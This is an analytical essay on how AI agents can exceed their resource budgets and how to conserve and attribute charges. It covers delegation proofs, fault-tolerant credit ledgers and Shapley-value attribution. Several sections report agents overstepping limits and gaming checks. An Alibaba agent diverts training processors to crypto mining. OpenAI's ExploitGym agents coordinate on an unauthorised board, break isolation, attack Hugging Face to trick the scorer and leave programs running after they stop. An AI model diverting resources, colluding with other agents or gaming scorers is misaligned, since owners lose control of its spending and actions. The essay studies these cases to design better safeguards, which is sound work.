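Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) recommends a video that the mathematician Hannah Fry released in May 2026 about an agent called Cass. According to Claw Times, Fry's team gave Cass a credit card, access to social media and a set of real tasks. One task was to buy paperclips. Cass failed to buy any, but it ran up more than 100 dollars in language model fees.

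*A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, which summarises the video, explains that Cass sent its entire chat history to the model again for every decision. This makes the cost grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 100 tokens to the history. After 1,000 steps the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 50 million tokens.

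The failed purchase would not have counted toward a limit on purchases. But the fees were for Cass's own use of the model, so an ordinary cap of the form c_A ≤ B would have applied to them. Neither this case nor that of the agent that overran its token budget in Ye and Tan's trial involved a helper, so neither is evidence about whether agents would use one.

Fry's team also asked Cass to start a business. Cass designed novelty mugs, opened an online shop and emailed a Guardian journalist to promote them. This is closer to acquisition, since customers' money and free publicity come from outside. If a ledger counts only the net fall in an agent's bank balance, each mug sold also gives the agent more to spend. The example supports only the premise that an agent can obtain resources outside its budget. It isn't evidence that an agent would seek income on its own initiative, because the team had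 asked for a business.

### Processors diverted to mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes agent behaviour that nobody asked for. The technical report covers ROME, a language model for agents developed by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, it compared their times with its training records and found that they occurred while an agent was using tools and running code.

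The team found that processors meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency (doing calculations in return for digital money). Mining was neither part of the tasks nor needed to complete them. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) that the researchers then tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training. Neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios's questions, so the account rests on the team's own report.

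The limit in this case restricted what the agent could do, not how many compute-hours it could use. A log of processor time might have shown nothing unusual, because the processors belonged to the team and were supposed to be busy. The firewall detected only the network traffic. Mining also converts compute into money, so an agent with spare compute and a tight budget could mine to get money that the owner never supplied.

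It isn't clear that the agent had a use for the money. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that it served some goal, but in describing the incident the team doesn't identify one or say how much computing the mining used. It is also unclear which model was responsible, because the description appears in a section on preparing training data, a stage for which the team also ran other models. The report is fair evidence that an agent can divert computing without instructions, but weak evidence that the agent did so to get more work done.

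### Shared budgets at OpenAI

The largest case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and budget. According to its technical report on the incident, the budgets allowed varying numbers of reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation.

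Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym scored their work, so that they could trick the scorer.

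Most of the tasks discussed on the board may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of them were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. In the loophole argument, an agent with an impossible task has a V_0 of zero, so any outside help that offers some chance of a passing score makes V_1 larger than V_0.

The agents' remaining budgets played a part in one exchange. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of notes. The second agent later organised hundreds of others, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random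 sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the second agent.

OpenAI had launched both agents and given each its own budget. The second agent took over the first one's work, but the first had not built or started the second. This was therefore a case of sharing, even though the outcome resembled the outsourcing in route 2.

Sharing can defeat the purpose of a budget without any agent exceeding it. Suppose ten agents each have their own task and 100,000 tokens. If seven of them spend all their tokens on the same task, that task receives 700,000 tokens, seven times its intended share, while every agent stays within its cap and the group stays within its total of a million. The owner wrongly assumed that an agent's budget also limits the effort spent on its task. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real ratio, because the company redacted the budget sizes from METR's report.

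The agents also acquired resources that were in no one's budget, including internet access and the use of a cloud machine that someone else had rented.

### What the group gained

METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments would help the other agents but could easily ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinators therefore looked for volunteers with little budget left, since they had the least to lose. This let the group benefit from the last part of an agent's budget, which was nearly useless to that agent.

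In one case, an agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for such an experiment because it reasoned that its own chances of success were already close to zero. The loophole argument assumes only that an agent doesn't mind who achieves its goal, but these agents gave up their own chances to help agents with different tasks.

Even so, the group didn't find a general way to trick the scorer during the days METR studied. METR also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

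The incident is also relevant to Salib's argument that an AI would hesitate to rely on another AI whose goals it couldn't check. Most of these agents shared their discoveries freely, and METR noticed none that accepted help while steering others towards their own tasks. But about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of a single research model, and almost all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is evidence about trust between copies and provides little evidence about whether an agent would trust a more capable successor.

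After one of the copies accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. METR found one agent that acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

### Were the agents trying to get round their budgets?

Nobody had told the agents to collaborate on ExploitGym, but their training had prepared them to do so. OpenAI trains its models to work together when it gives them a tool for it. In a later review, OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels during training, and that training had reinforced this. In May 2026, for example, an agent left a note asking other agents to upload a file it couldn't reach. METR adds that agents from other companies have also used improvised message boards.

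The agents don't seem to have joined the attack mainly because of their budgets. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers, with some showing both. Getting round a budget wasn't among the listed motives. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and it warns that the AI agents it relied on were often unreliable.

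OpenAI's figures also suggest that a larger budget wouldn't have prevented the sharing. Agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to use the message board, whereas we would expect the opposite if small budgets had driven them to it. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that runs for longer has more opportunities to find the board. Still, it suggests that a tight cap may limit an agent's search for helpers as well as its work.

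The rate may be different in ordinary products because OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. That experiment didn't measure how often agents share work.

### How close has any system come to an escape?

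Some agents in the July incident left behind small programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had stopped. One agent noted in its reasoning that it would never see the results, but that setting up the program would be altruistic. These programs come close to being successors, because they kept running after the agents that made them had stopped and they served a shared aim. But the agents built them to collect information, not to do work that exceeded the agents' own budgets.

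Starting a helper is no longer difficult for an AI agent. OpenAI's models can launch a small number of subagents when the company gives them a tool for it. METR's investigators used agents that managed large nested trees of subagents, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits supplied by OpenAI. The people in charge had authorised all of this, so it is evidence that an agent can start a helper, but not that it would do so to get round a cap.

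A helper that has to find its own computing and keep itself running is harder to build. *RepliBench*, a 2025 evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models separately on obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) out of a secured system, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

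The institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent, but cautioned that a real-world attempt would be unlikely to succeed. These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers told the models what to do, so the scores measure the models' ability to self-replicate, not how likely they are to try it unprompted.

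The archive example requires much less than self-replication, because A doesn't need to steal its own weights or hide a copy. If a volunteer opens the account for the outside computer, A doesn't need to pass an identity check either.

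## How can a budget be passed on without multiplying?

Suppose the owner lets A start helpers and gives every helper the same cap as A, 100 compute-hours. A starts three helpers, and each of those starts three more. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents, which together can use 1,300 compute-hours. One more level would bring the total to 40 agents and 4,000 compute-hours without any agent exceeding its cap.

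To prevent this, a helper's budget has to come out of its parent's. For every agent X,

u_X + (the sum of the budgets X hands down) ≤ B_X

where B_X is X's budget and u_X is what X uses itself. An hour that X hands down is an hour that X can no longer use. The same 13 agents could then divide A's 100 compute-hours like this:

| Level | Agents | Budget of each | Own use of each | Handed down by each | Own use of the whole level |
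|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 10 | 3 × 30 = 90 | 10 |
| Helpers | 3 | 30 | 6 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 18 |
| Their helpers | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 72 |

The last column adds up to 100. The rule guarantees that the total never exceeds A's budget, whatever the shape of the tree. Let T_X be everything that X and all the agents below it use. The claim is that T_X ≤ B_X for every X, and the proof works upwards from the bottom:

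1. An agent with no helpers hands nothing down, so T_X = u_X, and the rule says that u_X ≤ B_X.
2. Now take an agent X whose helpers all satisfy the claim. T_X is u_X plus the totals of its helpers. Each helper's total is at most that helper's budget, so T_X is at most u_X plus the budgets X handed down. By the rule, that is at most B_X.
3. Step 1 covers the bottom of the tree, and step 2 carries the claim up one level at a time until it reaches A.

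Mathematicians call this proof by induction. It works for any finite number of helpers and levels.

The term u_X is easy to forget, but without it the budget would still multiply, though by the number of levels and not by the number of agents. Suppose one rule capped the total budget X hands down at B_X, and a separate rule capped X's own use at B_X. A could then use 100 compute-hours itself and hand down another 100. Its helpers could do the same with what they received, and so could theirs. With three levels, the total would be 300 compute-hours.

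Elapsed time is an exception. Three helpers that work in parallel for an hour still finish within the hour, so a parent can give each of them all its remaining time without extending the deadline.

### Older versions of the rule

Operating systems had this problem before AI agents did. On Unix-like systems, a process that starts another passes on its limit on processor time, but the new process's usage is counted from zero. A process with a limit of 100 seconds can therefore start ten more with 100 seconds each. Resource containers, a research design from the late 1990s, instead count work toward the activity it serves, whichever process does it. Linux's control groups can put a process and everything it starts under one limit, and a group inside another group can't use more than the outer one allows.

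Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, charges for computation in units called gas. When one program calls another, it passes on some of its gas, and whatever the second program uses is deducted from the first program's supply. Since *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) took effect, a call can receive at most 63/64 of the caller's remaining gas. If every caller passes on as much as it can, the 44th call in a chain receives about half the original gas, and the 1,024th receives about a ten-millionth.

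The subtraction conserves gas, not the fraction. Ethereum's *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs* describes the 63/64 rule as a de facto limit on how deeply calls can nest. According to Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021), a critical history of the rule, it goes back to a proposal to remove a fixed limit of 1,024 nested calls. The fraction also leaves each caller some gas for its own work, as u_X does in the conservation rule.

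### Dividing a budget among agents

The contract that Ye and Tan propose for AI agents has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I and O specify what the agent receives and what it has to deliver. S lists the skills and tools it may use, R its resource budgets, and T its time limits. Φ says what counts as success, and Ψ says which events end the contract regardless. An agent that divides up a job writes a contract of the same form for each worker, and a worker can do likewise for workers of its own. At each step the workers' budgets must satisfy

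Σ R_i ≤ R_parent

This formula leaves out the parent's own use. Ye and Tan separately suggest that the parent keep a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent, for coordination and unexpected use. When a worker finishes early, its unused budget goes back into a common pool.

They tried this on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered material, a second analysed it and a third wrote the report. The three shared a budget of 100,000 tokens, and the first could make at most six web searches. None of the 50 trials violated the conservation rule.

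That result concerns the budgets, not what the agents used. The software checks the sum when it hands the budgets out, so we should expect zero violations if it adds correctly. One of the 50 trials included the agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. It went over by 16,000 tokens, more than a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent would have covered. Whether the group stayed under 100,000 would then depend on how much the other two agents left unused.

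The overrun breaks the first step of the induction, which requires u_X ≤ B_X for every agent. A monitor that checks usage only after each call can't guarantee that.

### Checking the budget before the work starts

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole tree of agents before any of them calls a language model. The system writes software, and its agents have roles such as researcher, coder and tester. Each agent has a budget with six entries: rounds of work, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents. The check goes through the tree once and rejects it if any agent has promised more than it has.

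The paper's theorem is that total use never exceeds the top-level budget, however often agents fail and retry, because each retry draws on the same pool as the first attempt. The stated assumptions are that every tool use consumes a fixed, known amount of the budget, that every search of the code stops at a fixed depth so no agent runs forever, and that an agent chooses among finitely many actions at each step.

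The full proof has to account for the parent's own use. Talluri and colleagues start from the weaker rule, in which only the helpers' budgets have to fit, and find that it bounds the total by u_X + B_X, which exceeds the budget B_X by the parent's own use, u_X. The proof works once they switch to the stronger rule. But the example in their diagram satisfies only the weaker one. The agent at the top has 30 rounds and 100 tool calls. Its three helpers receive 15, 5 and 10 rounds, and 50, 15 and 35 calls. That leaves nothing for the top agent, so if it used even one round itself, the total could reach 31.

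The stronger rule is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows in advance how much an agent will use. The check therefore has to use a ceiling on each agent's own use, which the designers set beforehand and the software enforces later. The check covers only the tree at the start, so it must be repeated if an agent adds a helper halfway through.

Enforcement is again the weak point. Talluri and colleagues say that their counter keeps every agent within its own budget, but before each round the counter checks only whether the agent has already reached a limit. An agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens passes this check. If the next round takes 6,000 tokens, their figure for a large step, the agent ends at 105,000. If each step really used a fixed and known number of tokens, the software could test whether the next one would fit, but the check they describe doesn't do that.

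Language models don't have fixed costs in any case. For costs that vary at random, Talluri and colleagues claim only that average use stays within the budget, and they add a formula for the chance of a large overrun. They call the chance of using double the budget vanishing at the sizes they worked with. For their smallest preset, with 5 rounds and 10,000 tokens, the formula gives

exp(−2 × 10,000² / (5 × 6,000²)) ≈ 0.33

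so it rules out a doubling in only about two thirds of runs. (The real chance may be much lower, because the formula gives an upper limit.) Their experiments don't settle the matter. They ran five short pipelines on a stand-in for real software projects, and although all five finished, that is a very small test of a budget.

A more reliable method is to deduct the most tokens a call could use before it starts, then return any it doesn't use. Suppose an agent has used 30,000 of its 40,000 tokens and its next call could take up to 20,000. The call doesn't start, even though it might have needed only 5,000. This method requires the provider to enforce a maximum on each call. It also leaves some of the budget unused, and returning tokens creates a new problem.

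### Lost replies, retries and broken connections

An agent that hands out budgets and takes them back has to know what has happened to them. When agents run on different computers, it sometimes doesn't. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* gives an example in which an owner allows two payments and three take place:

1. A coordinator gives helpers P and Q one payment each, which satisfies the conservation rule.
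2. Q makes its payment.
3. P sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while the coordinator assumes that P has failed and takes P's payment back.
4. The coordinator gives the returned payment to Q, and Q spends it.
5. P's original request, which was only slow, goes through.

Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the coordinator still can't tell a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. A refund is safe only if the request never arrived.

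Retries can also cause overspending, because the recipient may pay twice if P gets no reply and sends its request again. When two agents lose contact with each other, each may see one payment left in its own copy of the records and make that payment. Once they reconnect, the records may settle on a balance of zero, which looks correct even though both payments were made.

The proposed remedy is to treat a budget as a set of individual credits, each with exactly one place at any moment:

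available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Each step moves credits without copying them. To make a payment, a helper first moves enough credits to "reserved" to cover the payment's maximum cost. Before the request goes out, the helper moves them to "quarantined" and signs a permit. The request then goes through a gateway, which checks the permit. If the gateway returns a receipt, the actual cost becomes "committed" and the rest becomes available again.

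If no reply comes, the credits stay in quarantine. They become available again only if the gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and never will. Otherwise, the owner can leave them there or write them off as "forfeited". In the example, P's credit would stay in quarantine, Q would get nothing extra, and the third payment couldn't happen. A retry doesn't cause a second payment because it carries the same identifying key as the first attempt, so the gateway returns the earlier result.

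Exclusive credits also prevent overspending when agents lose contact, but they can force an agent to refuse a payment the budget could cover. The paper proves that no design can both guarantee the limit and let every disconnected agent approve payments on its own. Suppose one payment remains, and two agents that have lost contact must each be able to approve it. If only one agent receives a request, that agent has to approve it. Neither can tell whether the other has received a request too, so if both do, both approve, and the budget is overspent. The only way to prevent this is to assign the last payment to one agent beforehand. The other must then refuse, even if the first never uses its credit.

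Credits can also be counted twice when branches of the work rejoin. An agent that combines the results of two helpers might add up the balances they report, even if both reports refer to the same credits. In one test, a deliberately weakened version of the design turned four credits into eight this way. The proper version merges credits only if they are current and don't overlap, and it uses up the originals when it does.

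The paper acknowledges that much of this comes from database research. Escrow methods set aside enough of a quantity that several users can change it at once without breaking a limit, and bounded counters share out the right to subtract among copies of the data that may lose contact with each other. The paper also builds on a system called Token Budgets, which documents 63 budget overruns in production and uses the rules of the programming language Rust to let a program hand over a budget but not duplicate it. That protects budgets inside one program, and the new scheme extends the protection to many programs on many machines.

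The proofs cover any number of agents and credits, but the tests are much smaller. A program checked all 16,592 states of a model with two credits and two actors and found no violation. A working prototype then stayed within budget over ten runs, with nine forced crashes in total. As the theory predicts, a version that gave refunds after a timeout failed. The tests used scripted events rather than a language model. The prototype also left out transfers between separate stores and the merging of branches, so the evidence for those comes from the proofs and the small models.

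### The five routes under a conserved budget

Conservation stops an agent from gaining compute by copying itself. In an earlier version of the archive example, A spent 90 of its 100 compute-hours starting nine copies of itself, and each copy then claimed a fresh cap of 100. Under the conservation rule, A and its copies would share the remaining 10 hours, so A would translate more by working alone.

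The trick depended on the wording of the cap. The five original routes depend on what the ledger can see, and there the results are less encouraging:

| Route | What a conserved budget controls | What it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building | The 10 compute-hours that start the successor, and any more that A hands it | 900 compute-hours on outside credits |
| 2. Outsourcing | 500 dollars | 400 compute-hours that the other operator bears |
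| 3. Borrowing | Payments that go through the checkpoint | Payments that the lender makes directly |
| 4. Hiring | 600 dollars | 40 hours of human work |
| 5. Persuading | At most, the number of letters | 300 hours of human work |

Credits handle borrowing better than the original ledger did. They are permission to spend, so a loan or gift of 5,000 dollars gives A more money but no more credits, and the checkpoint still blocks any payment beyond the first 1,000 dollars. The extra money helps A only if A can spend it without going through the checkpoint.

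Outsourcing turns one resource into another. The fault-tolerant scheme keeps a separate account for each resource and forbids exchange between them unless the owner has authorised a rate. This prevents unauthorised swaps of dollars for compute-hours inside the ledger, but A can still buy a translation made on someone else's computers.

To limit A's use of volunteers, the owner could give it a budget of messages, since a ledger of this kind can count any action that passes through the gateway. If A had a budget of ten messages, it couldn't send more by having its helpers write for it. This limits how often A can ask for help but not how much help it gets, because a message uses one unit whether nobody answers or many people do.

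A conserved budget also limits only the total, so agents can still pool their budgets on one task, as they did in OpenAI's incident.

### What the proofs take for granted

The induction adds up the recorded use of every agent in the tree, so it leaves out any helper that nobody entered there and any use that nobody recorded. Each of these guarantees therefore assumes mediation, meaning that every use of the resource passes through the checkpoint. If that holds, total use stays within the budget.

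*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* states as one of its nine assumptions that an agent has no password or path that would let it act without going through the gateway. The theorem doesn't cover hidden channels or credentials that the agent holds itself. The scheme also assumes that agents can't forge receipts or alter the records, and that the receipts are truthful. If a provider leaves some charges out of its usage report, the guarantee covers only the reported charges, not the eventual bill.

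Talluri and colleagues list three assumptions, but they rely just as much on a fourth, mediation. Their coder agents can run code, and if one runs a script that calls an outside language model, the counter records one tool call and none of the tokens that model uses. The script isn't an agent with a contract, so it isn't in the tree, and the check before the start can't reject it. Ye and Tan's monitor, which intercepts the agent's actions one at a time, would also miss those tokens.

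Whether mediation holds depends on security, and better budget arithmetic can't ensure it. An owner can make it more likely by keeping passwords away from the agent, blocking its network access and running its code on machines that the ledger covers. These measures may still fail. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation reached the internet anyway. With good enough security, though, A couldn't start the successor in route 1 on outside credits, because that would take an action that the checkpoint could block.

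Security does less to constrain the people in routes 4 and 5. Even if the owner inspects every letter A sends, the owner has no checkpoint that could stop a volunteer from working at their own desk. The 300 hours were never in A's budget, so A could get them without multiplying it. They count toward the total only if a rule attributes them to A.

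## When should a resource held by someone else be charged to the agent?

The most direct attribution rule compares what happens with what would have happened if A had done nothing. Let X be everything that anyone, including A, spends on A's goal. A's policy π is the rule by which it chooses its actions, and π_0 is a policy of doing nothing. The counterfactual charge is

charge = E[X | π] − E[X | π_0]

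In route 1 of the archive example, A spends 10 compute-hours starting a successor that runs for another 900. If nobody else would have translated the archive, E[X | π_0] is zero and A is charged 910 compute-hours, about nine times its cap.

In route 5, volunteers work for 300 hours after reading A's letter. If they would have spent 60 hours on the archive anyway, A is charged for the other 240. Their hours therefore have a weight of 0.8 in the weighted cap, compared with 1 for the successor's hours. A is not charged for the work of strangers who would have come without it.

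An expected value is a weak basis for a cap, though. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of attracting 9,000 hours of outside computing adds only 90 hours to the charge, which fits within a cap of 100. The owner can also limit the chance of a large overrun, or wait and charge for the hours that people and machines actually worked. Even then, E[X | π_0] remains an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened that month if A had done nothing.

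"Doing nothing" isn't always a sensible comparison either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent that takes over a moving car can't safely do nothing. The archive has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the owner switched A on to replace two clerks, who would otherwise have spent 200 hours on the archive that month. Then E[X | π_0] is 200 hours of human work, so A can recruit volunteers for 200 hours and none of that time is charged to it.

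The causal facts don't tell the owner which comparison to use. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argued for a similar reason that equations describing what affects what can't settle questions of causation by themselves. He added a theory of defaults, meaning assumptions about what normally happens. For the archive, a reasonable default might be that A translates with its own 100 compute-hours and contacts nobody, while the clerks stay in their new jobs.

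### Two letters to one donor

The counterfactual charge has a problem when another agent wants the same resource. Suppose agents A and Z, which have different owners, each write to a donor, who then gives the archive $5,000.

If either letter would have been enough, the donor would have given the money without A's letter, and the same is true of Z's, so neither agent is charged for the gift. If the donor needed both letters, the gift depended on each agent. Each is then charged the full 5,000 dollars, and the two ledgers record 10,000 dollars for a gift of 5,000.

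Lawyers call this comparison the but-for test: but for A's letter, would the donor have given the money? Halpern (2015) discusses the same two patterns in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, using the example of a forest fire. In one pattern, either lightning or an arsonist's match is enough to start the fire, and in the other, both are needed.

Agents could exploit the case in which either letter alone is enough. If A and Z both wrote to every donor, neither letter would ever be necessary, so neither agent would be charged.

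Timing also complicates the but-for test. Suppose A's letter arrives on Monday and the donor pays at once. Z's equally persuasive letter arrives on Tuesday, and the donor throws it away. Although A's letter clearly brought in the money, A is still charged nothing under the test, because Z's letter would have worked a day later.

### Which letter brought in the money?

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, developed a definition of actual causation to handle such cases. It describes a situation with variables, and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, an event caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

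1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If some of the other variables had kept the values they really had, changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event meets conditions 1 and 2.

In the late letter example, one variable is whether the donor acted on Z's letter, and the donor didn't. If we hold that fixed and remove A's letter, there is no gift, so A's letter is a cause. Removing Z's letter makes no difference, no matter what else we hold fixed, so it isn't a cause.

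If the letters arrive together and either is enough, then under the 2015 version the two letters are jointly the cause, and each is part of it. Earlier versions also allowed other variables to be set to values they didn't actually have, so one could suppose that Z hadn't written, in which case the gift would have depended on A. Under those versions, each letter is a cause in its own right.

The answer depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits which letter the donor acted on, the late letter looks the same as one that arrived on time. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is right, and that the best anyone can do is show it is useful. An owner would therefore have to choose the variables before A acts, since A would benefit from a model that omitted the details counting against A.

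### From a cause to an amount

A ledger needs a number, not just a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If the event isn't a cause, the degree is zero. In an election that one side wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

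Suppose the ledger multiplies the gift by this degree. When either letter is enough, the gift depends on A's letter only if one thing changes and Z doesn't write. The degree is therefore 1/2, and each agent is charged 2,500 dollars. When both letters are necessary, the gift depends on each letter without any change, so the degree is 1 and each agent is charged 5,000 dollars. The formula ensures that the gift is charged to someone, but it can still charge the full amount to both agents.

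The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, solves both. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and that each pays for whatever its arrival adds to the total. An agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all the possible orders. In symbols, if v(S) is the amount the donor would give if only the agents in group S wrote, agent j pays

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

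where n is the number of agents and the sum covers every group S that doesn't include j.

With two agents there are only two orders. When either letter is enough, whoever joins first adds 5,000 dollars and the other adds nothing. When both are necessary, whoever joins first adds nothing and the other adds 5,000. Either way, A's average is

(5,000 + 0) / 2 = 2,500 dollars.

| Rule | Each pays if either letter is enough | Total | Each pays if both are necessary | Total |
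|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Degree of responsibility | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Shapley value | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They rely on an earlier proof that it is the only rule that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the total, an agent's share does not depend on its name, and an agent's share does not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises.

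Their measure assigns less blame for outcomes that were hard to avoid, an allowance that a ledger should not make. In their example, five members of a seven-person committee vote against a bill that everyone wants to pass. A member who could have switched sides at a cost of 2,000 has a degree of blame of 0.073, while one who could have switched for 500 has a degree of 0.120. This seems fair for blame, but 300 hours of volunteer work contribute just as much to A's goal however hard it would have been for A to manage without them.

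The Shapley value doesn't account for which letter actually worked. It charges Z 2,500 dollars for a letter that was thrown away, because that letter would have been enough on its own. The degree of responsibility correctly charges Z nothing, but A's degree could be 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows the odd possibility that the donor would have ignored Z's letter even if A hadn't written.

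Both methods are slow with many agents. The Shapley formula covers every possible group of agents, and thirty agents can form more than a billion groups. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing degrees of responsibility is also very hard in general. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a tree search to look for the actual causes. That may make the calculation practical, but a search that stops early could miss a cause and overlook a responsible agent.

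Some evidence suggests that degrees of responsibility match people's judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science, describes experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people judge responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did. People might therefore find charges based on degrees of responsibility fairer, but these charges wouldn't necessarily keep an agent within its budget.

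### Why no division is ideal

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares ways of dividing blame when several agents together do worse than they could have. One method, which resembles the but-for test, blames each agent for the improvement it could have made by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs.

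A simulation tested this rule on four agents that all made the wrong choice. When any one agent could have avoided the shortfall alone, the rule assigned the whole shortfall to each of the four, so the total was four times too high. When avoiding it would have taken two agents, the rule assigned nothing to any of them. Under the Shapley value, the agents' shares added up to exactly the whole shortfall in every version of the task.

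They also prove that no rule can have four attractive properties at once. Translated from blame into charges, the properties are:

- **Efficiency.** The charges add up to the total.
- **Symmetry.** Agents that contribute equally pay equally.
- **Invariance.** An agent that never adds anything pays nothing.
- **Performance monotonicity.** An agent doesn't pay more for switching to a policy that leaves the total the same or lower.

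The donor who needs only one letter shows why these conditions conflict. If only Z writes, invariance means A is charged nothing, so efficiency means Z is charged the full 5,000 dollars. If A writes too, the gift is still 5,000 dollars, and symmetry means each agent is charged 2,500. But A's letter hasn't raised the total, so under performance monotonicity A should still be charged nothing.

The Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity, which can give an agent a bad incentive. Suppose agent Z has asked a translators' club that will give the archive 400 hours however many agents ask. Agent A could also ask the club, which would add nothing, or ask a school that would give another 100 hours. Under the Shapley value, A is charged for 200 hours if it asks the club and 100 if it asks the school. A is therefore charged less for choosing the option that brings in more outside help.

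Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation, which never assigns more than the total and has a weaker form of performance monotonicity. But in their simulation, it assigned less and less blame as the task required more coordination. That may be acceptable for blame, but it would recreate the loophole in a resource cap, because agents could reduce their charges by making the help depend on several of them. An owner would do better to insist on efficiency, so that the charges add up to the total, and accept the bad incentive.

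### When a person decides in between

After A sends the letter, each volunteer decides freely whether to help. That decision might seem to break the causal connection between the letter and the work, so that the hours count as the volunteer's alone.

None of these formal definitions makes such an exception. Halpern discusses a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. If only C shoots, loading B's gun isn't a cause of the death. But if only B shoots, the loading and the shooting are both causes, because the prisoner would have lived if either hadn't happened. Similarly, the agent isn't charged for a letter asking for a gift if the donor refuses, but if the donor agrees, the letter and the donor's decision both cause the gift.

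People's freedom to decide affects the charge by changing the probability that they help. Suppose A writes to 100 people, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to work for 30 hours, so the expected help is 300 hours. If each person had a 2 per cent chance of volunteering without the letter, the expected help would have been 60 hours anyway, so A is charged for the other 240. The charge includes the full 30 hours for anyone who agrees because of the letter, however freely they decided, and nothing for anyone who would have made the same decision without it.

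The owner also has to decide whether people count as players in the Shapley calculation. If the donor is a player and A is the only agent, neither can produce the gift alone, so each has a share of 2,500 dollars. If the money comes from a foundation whose nine trustees must all agree, there are ten players and A's share falls to 500 dollars. The other 4,500 dollars would go uncharged, because the trustees have no ledgers. A could then reduce its charge by approaching institutions with large boards. It's therefore better to divide the charge among the agents only and treat people's decisions as part of how the world responds.

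A stricter version of the exception is more plausible. A volunteer might read A's letter, found a national translation society and recruit thousands of members, who spend 50,000 hours on the archive over the following years. None of this would have happened without the letter, so the counterfactual charge includes all 50,000 hours. But those hours also depended on many later decisions by people A never contacted. The objection to charging A for all of them depends on how far ahead A could see, and it also applies to effects that involve no human choice.

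### A tool that a thousand firms use

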